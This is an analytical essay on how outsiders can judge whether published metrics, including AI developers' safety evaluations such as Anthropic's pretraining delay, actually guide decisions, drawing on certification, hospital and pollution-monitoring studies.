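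Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These changes are harder to dismiss as publicity, because a company that wanted only that could have announced a delay without giving up so much engineering time. The figures come from Amodei, but a listed company would take a considerable risk by inventing them.

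The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its staff can keep improving their methods while the training run is delayed. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI).

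| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

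The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it continues throughout a period of very rapid AI progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. All five estimates depend on the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the new pledge to slowing to 85.

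Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", which is reasonable if he was measuring the commercial cost. Lifland was measuring how much time the world gains. Neither figure shows whether the delay achieved its stated purpose, which depends on how much Anthropic's security and alignment improve by January. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied, but nobody outside knows what would satisfy it. If the training run begins on time, outsiders won't be able to tell from that whether the work succeeded or Anthropic lost patience.

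### The decisions outsiders never see

The public record leaves out many of the decisions that would show tests working, because when a test prevents a release there is usually no product, system card or public complaint. OpenAI's April 2025 update is well documented because the launch process failed. If OpenAI had heeded its expert testers, it would have held the update back and hardly anyone would have heard of it.

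Suppose tests at an invented group of developers raise serious concerns about 20 models:

| What the developer does | Models | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons the release | 3 | Nothing |
| Fixes the problem before release | 12 | An ordinary release with good scores |
| Releases the model unchanged | 5 | A release, and perhaps a scandal |

The tests changed 15 of the 20 decisions. An outsider who learns only about the five ignored warnings would conclude that test results never change anything. If the developers instead announce the three abandoned releases and keep the ignored warnings private, the outsider would conclude that developers always act on a bad result.

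Developers have reasons to hide that they ignored a warning or abandoned a model. Disclosing the first could bring lawsuits or an investigation, while disclosing the second could show competitors what is possible or worry investors. But holding a model back also looks responsible, so a company that is late for commercial reasons may be tempted to cite safety. The public record can therefore understate the influence of tests, because prevented releases are invisible, or overstate it, because developers choose which acts of caution to announce, and nobody outside the companies knows which error is larger.

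Anthropic's risk report covers an internal model, which outsiders usually don't hear about. The model, called Model 2, was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had not released it by 15 July. Anthropic may have held it back because of a worrying test result, but Model 2 may equally have been a research model that the company never meant to sell.

Outside evaluators could fill some of the gap if they saw models before release and stayed long enough to see what managers did with the results. Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, but such access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company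 said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate when developers are racing each other, but it is strongest for the most capable models, where outsiders most need to know whether a test changed the release decision.

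## How to tell measurement that guides decisions from measurement for show

Outsiders usually can't watch managers decide what to do about a metric, so they have to judge from signs such as whether the organisation publishes its bad results. These signs can make one answer more likely but rarely settle the question. AI has no standard test for whether a metric guides decisions. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) calls the lack of standard definitions and measures a significant barrier to studying misleading corporate claims about AI.

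### Why costly signs tell more than cheap ones

A sign is informative only if it is more common among organisations that use their metric than among those that publish it for show. In an invented example, 100 genuine programmes and 100 symbolic ones otherwise look alike from outside. A long methods section, which takes little effort, appears in 80 of the genuine programmes and 40 of the symbolic ones. A product launch delayed by a bad result, which is costly, appears in 60 of the genuine programmes and 10 of the symbolic ones.

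| Sign | Genuine programmes with it | Symbolic programmes with it | Chance of being genuine if present | Chance of being genuine if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 80 | 40 | 80 / 120 = 67% | 20 / 80 = 25% |
| Costly | 60 | 10 | 60 / 70 = 86% | 40 / 130 = 31% |

A delayed launch is stronger evidence that measurement guides decisions than a sign that is easier to produce. But fewer genuine programmes show it, because many never have occasion to delay a launch, so its absence is slightly weaker evidence that a programme is for show than the absence of the easier sign.

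The general rule, known as Bayes' rule, is:

odds after = odds before × (share of genuine programmes with the sign / share of symbolic programmes with it)

The sign that is easy to produce therefore doubles the odds that a programme is genuine, and the one that is hard to produce multiplies them by six. The starting odds matter too. If only one programme in five is genuine, the hard sign raises the probability to 60% and the easy one to 33%. A reader who finds both signs can multiply their effects only if the signs occur independently, and they may not, because a good publicity department may produce several at once.

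A certification can be expensive without being informative. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared two seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year for its seal and BBBOnLine up to $7,000. Edelman used automatic tests that checked about half a million popular sites for problems such as spyware and junk email. Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% failed, compared with 2.5% of sites without one, so the seal was a reason to trust a site slightly less. Only 1% of the sites with BBBOnLine's privacy seal failed.

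TRUSTe and BBBOnLine charged similar fees, but TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own assessments, while BBBOnLine required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. A fee costs honest and dishonest sites the same amount, but a check on past complaints is much harder for a dishonest site to pass.

The evidence for the stricter seal is thin because only three of its 287 sites failed, which could be luck. Edelman also sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the tests. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn its seal and every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, since a seal can improve the sites that get it and still attract worse sites than average.

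CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes several ways a signal can be costly. Making a public promise penalises the sender if it breaks the promise. Other costs come up front or in instalments, such as paying for continued outside verification. The sender can recover some upfront costs later, depending on how it behaves, and these seem especially useful for judging metrics. A refinery that buys leak detectors recovers some of the money if it repairs the leaks they find, but not if it ignores the readings.

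### Eight signs and how they fail

The research on published metrics suggests looking for eight signs:

1. The organisation states in advance what it will do about a bad result.
2. It publishes its bad results.
3. It gives the method, the denominator, the version tested and the uncertainty.
4. Independent people can check the raw data.
5. The metric agrees with an outcome that doesn't count towards the score.
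6. Results don't pile up just inside a threshold or at the top grade.
7. A result has moved money, staff or schedules.
8. The organisation lists its changes to the metric.

A consequence stated in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away, so an organisation that doesn't mean to act has a reason to avoid stating one. It can also state one and still avoid acting, by choosing a threshold it never expects to cross or by deciding for itself whether it has crossed it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes this criticism of AI safety frameworks, in which the developer selects the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about promises between rival states, describes a stronger commitment, the "foreclosure guarantee", which makes breaking the promise difficult or impossible. An AI developer could do something close to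 this by giving an outside body control over a release. The lack of a stated consequence doesn't prove that an organisation won't act. Anthropic, for example, restricted Claude Mythos Preview although, by its own account, its framework did not require it to.

Bad results embarrass an organisation and may drive customers away, so one that only wants to look good will usually keep them private. It can still admit to small faults, or to old ones it has already fixed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that AI developers may disclose selectively, but argues that this becomes harder if a model's documentation has to agree with its usage policy and licence. Bad figures are sometimes useful to an organisation, as when Scottish hospitals used theirs to ask for money. An organisation that looks hard for faults will also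 find more of them, so a short list of failures isn't necessarily better than a long one.

Details of method let other people repeat a measurement and judge how much of the result is luck. A small firm's injury rate can be mostly luck. The denominator matters because an organisation can leave out cases in which it would do badly. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou found that the sampling rate of an air pollution monitor in Jersey City fell by 33% on days when officials had warned of high pollution. After testing more than 1,300 American monitors, they found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Without a list of the missing days, an average from such a monitor could make the air seem cleaner than it was. Still, a methods section takes little more than an analyst's time, so thoroughness is easy to fake, and a small organisation may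 omit the section only because it has no analyst.

Independent checks make it risky to report false figures, but much less so if the organisation controls the checker. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. For particulate matter, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but 59% actually did. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to carry out in full, so anyone who knew both prices could have guessed that many auditors skipped some tests.

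An organisation may win over a checker it didn't choose. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of China, found a clear drop in air pollution around the time cities signed contracts with the firms assigned to run their monitoring stations. The cities may have bought more favourable readings through these contracts. Closed data don't prove bad faith, though, since a hospital, for example, has to protect its patients' privacy.

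The best evidence that a metric is accurate is probably that it agrees with an outcome that isn't scored, because people have less reason to manipulate a figure that earns them nothing. For example, an ambulance service could compare its response times with the number of patients its crews revive. An organisation can fake agreement by trying many outcomes and reporting only the one that fits. Agreement can also be a coincidence. In Los Angeles, food poisoning fell after restaurant grading began, but for other reasons.

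When many results cluster at a threshold, the records have often been altered. Gujarat's auditors reported nearly three-quarters of plants just below the particulate limit, while the engineers found only 19% there. A careful cheater can avoid this pattern by spreading out the false figures.

A pile-up just before a limit can also accompany a real improvement. English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within four hours. NBER's research summary *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018) reports that visits were 2.5 times as likely to end in the ten minutes before the limit as in any other ten-minute period. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2023), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye estimated that the target shortened affected patients' visits by 21 minutes and reduced their deaths by 14%, although hospitals also admitted some patients apparently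 just to meet the limit. The estimate of deaths is less certain than one from a randomised trial, because every hospital had the target. It assumes that the patients staff hurried through were much like the others, and the available patient data support this.

One sign that a metric guides decisions is that money, staff or schedules change in response to it, since these are harder to change for show than words. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that organisations send "natural" signals through their ordinary business, such as their spending. English hospitals faced a fine of about $300 for each late patient in weeks when they missed the waiting-time target, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Gruber and colleagues report that hospitals installed systems to track waiting times, and that most departments employed people to monitor patients'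 progress. An organisation can fake this sign by crediting a metric with a decision it had already made, which is roughly what sceptics suspected Anthropic of doing with its six-week delay. Managers can also spend money in response to a bad metric, so the sign shows only that a metric has influence.

A list of changes helps readers notice when an organisation has made its own test easier. Zhu found that AI developers are less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Zhu also warns that a developer required to list changes could comply in form only, for instance by marking every edit without flagging the important ones. Developers can also avoid a list by changing a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced at the same web address or under the same version label, two of them with material changes. A long list isn't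 a bad sign in itself, since an organisation that relies on a metric will keep finding things to fix.

### Whether a certificate identifies safe firms or makes them safer

A certificate can lead customers to believe that a firm is safe even if getting it hasn't made the firm any safer. OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing health and safety at work, is a good test of whether this happens, because a workplace had to set up certain procedures to get the certificate but didn't have to reach any particular injury rate.

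*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found support for both claims in the United States, using certification records from 1995 to 2016 and injury data from a compulsory government survey. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces. LRQA, a company that sells certification, reports in its podcast *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system* that in an earlier draft of the study, each additional case of injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds of getting certified within two years.

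To find out whether certification also made workplaces safer, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their case numbers changed. They estimated that certified workplaces had 20% fewer cases than would be expected without certification. In an invented example, if both groups started at 10 cases a year and the uncertified group fell to 9, a 20% difference would put the certified group at 7.2. Matching can't remove every difference, though. A new manager who cares about safety might both seek a certificate and reduce injuries in other ways.

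A Danish study supports only the claim that certificates identify safer workplaces. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was 14% lower two years before certification and 15% lower three years after it, so the certificate itself seems to have made almost no difference. But preparing for certification may have already made the adopters safer.

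Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. The American result covers all injuries and illnesses that employers recorded, while the Danish one mainly covers severe accidents in an insurance register. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dyreborg and colleagues found no fall in less serious reportable accidents either. The evidence that certificates identify safer workplaces is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make workplaces safer. Certificates may not identify safer workplaces everywhere, though, since two smaller Spanish studies mentioned in the LRQA podcast found that firms that sought certification had worse records than others.

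An average across certified workplaces can also hide some that are certified only for show. Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces. A small group of certified ones reported many formal procedures but few specific measures to prevent harm, which could mean that the procedures were for show.

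A certificate can help a customer pick the safer of two suppliers even if it doesn't make suppliers safer, but a government that wants to make it compulsory needs it to improve safety. Once every supplier must have the certificate, customers can no longer use it to tell suppliers apart. The same is true of a compulsory badge on software repositories.

### The signs in five earlier cases

Some of the eight signs concern a metric's influence and others its accuracy, so counting how many are present is a poor way to judge it. A stated consequence or a changed budget suggests that managers take the metric seriously, while open data or agreement with an outside outcome suggests that it is accurate enough to rely on.

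| Case | Signs present | Signs missing | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| English ambulance ratings | Consequence stated in advance; bad results published; vehicles bought and shifts changed | Smooth results around 8 minutes | Guided decisions, with some gaming |
| Injury rate at Texas City | Staff time and managers' decisions followed the number | Agreement with leaks, which were outside the score | Guided decisions badly |
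| New York hiring-software audits | Some bad ratios published | Consequence for a bad ratio; complete data | Probably for show in most cases |
| San Diego restaurant grades | Every grade made public | Spread of grades; smooth scores around 90 | Little help to customers, though owners may fear a B |
| Anthropic's safety framework | Consequences stated in advance; most revisions marked up | Marked-up copy of the largest revision; independent judgement of thresholds | Unclear |

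The Texas City rate looks better than the hiring audits when judged only by its influence on decisions, but it probably did more harm because it reassured executives who had other warnings. For Anthropic's framework, the most useful additional evidence would be a case in which a published threshold forced managers to make a decision they would rather have avoided.

### When organisations learn the signs

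Organisations may game any published list of signs. A company that knows outsiders look for bad results can publish a few harmless ones. Suppose that, in the invented example, imitation raises the number of symbolic programmes with the costly sign from 10 to 50. The probability that a programme with the sign is genuine then falls from 86% to 55% (60 / 110).

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* lists this drift in a signal's meaning as something to consider when judging AI developers. The meaning of TRUSTe's seal seems to have drifted in this way. By Edelman's measure, none of the 28 sites that held the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 holders in January 2006. Edelman had only recent tests, so these figures assume that sites had not changed their behaviour since they first held the seal.

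However, an organisation sometimes has to do something useful to game a sign. If a company opens its raw data only to impress customers, other people can still check its figures. As more companies do this, customers can infer less about any one of them from the sign, but everyone can check more figures. The objection is strongest for signs that consist only of words.

Unannounced checks are harder to game because people don't know when to behave well. In the United States, many monitors recorded particle pollution only every sixth day, on dates the Environmental Protection Agency published a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare the air on those days with the air on other days. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and more than 7% lower where a county had recently come close to the legal limit. Monitors that ran every day showed no such gap.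 On monitored days, cities were also 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less. The scheduled readings could therefore make the air seem cleaner than it usually was, even if nobody falsified them.

Duflo and colleagues tested a system to keep auditors honest at 233 plants in Gujarat, chosen randomly from 473. The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. If the engineers chose readings independently, there was an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that they would repeat at least one reading from an auditor who had falsified ten, counting only the falsified readings.

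The new system made auditors 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, though some readings still clustered just below the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The plants also polluted less, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones. But the researchers introduced all the changes together, so they can't tell how much the surprise visits contributed.

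Rotating the measures should also help, though the case for it rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Suppose an index tracks 20 safety practices and publishes results for five each year, chosen at random. A company that improves only last year's five is unlikely to be scored on the same five again. The drawback is that readers can't easily compare one year with the next, as happened when researchers rewrote the criteria for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. An index could reduce this problem by keeping a few measures fixed and rotating the others.

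Keeping some measures private makes it harder to prepare for them, which is why teachers don't hand out exam questions in advance. An AI evaluator could hold back part of a safety test so that a developer can't train its model on the answers. But a secret measure puts no public pressure on anyone until somebody publishes the result, and outsiders have to trust that the test is fair. Evaluators could publish the questions once they have stopped using them, so that other people can check them for mistakes.
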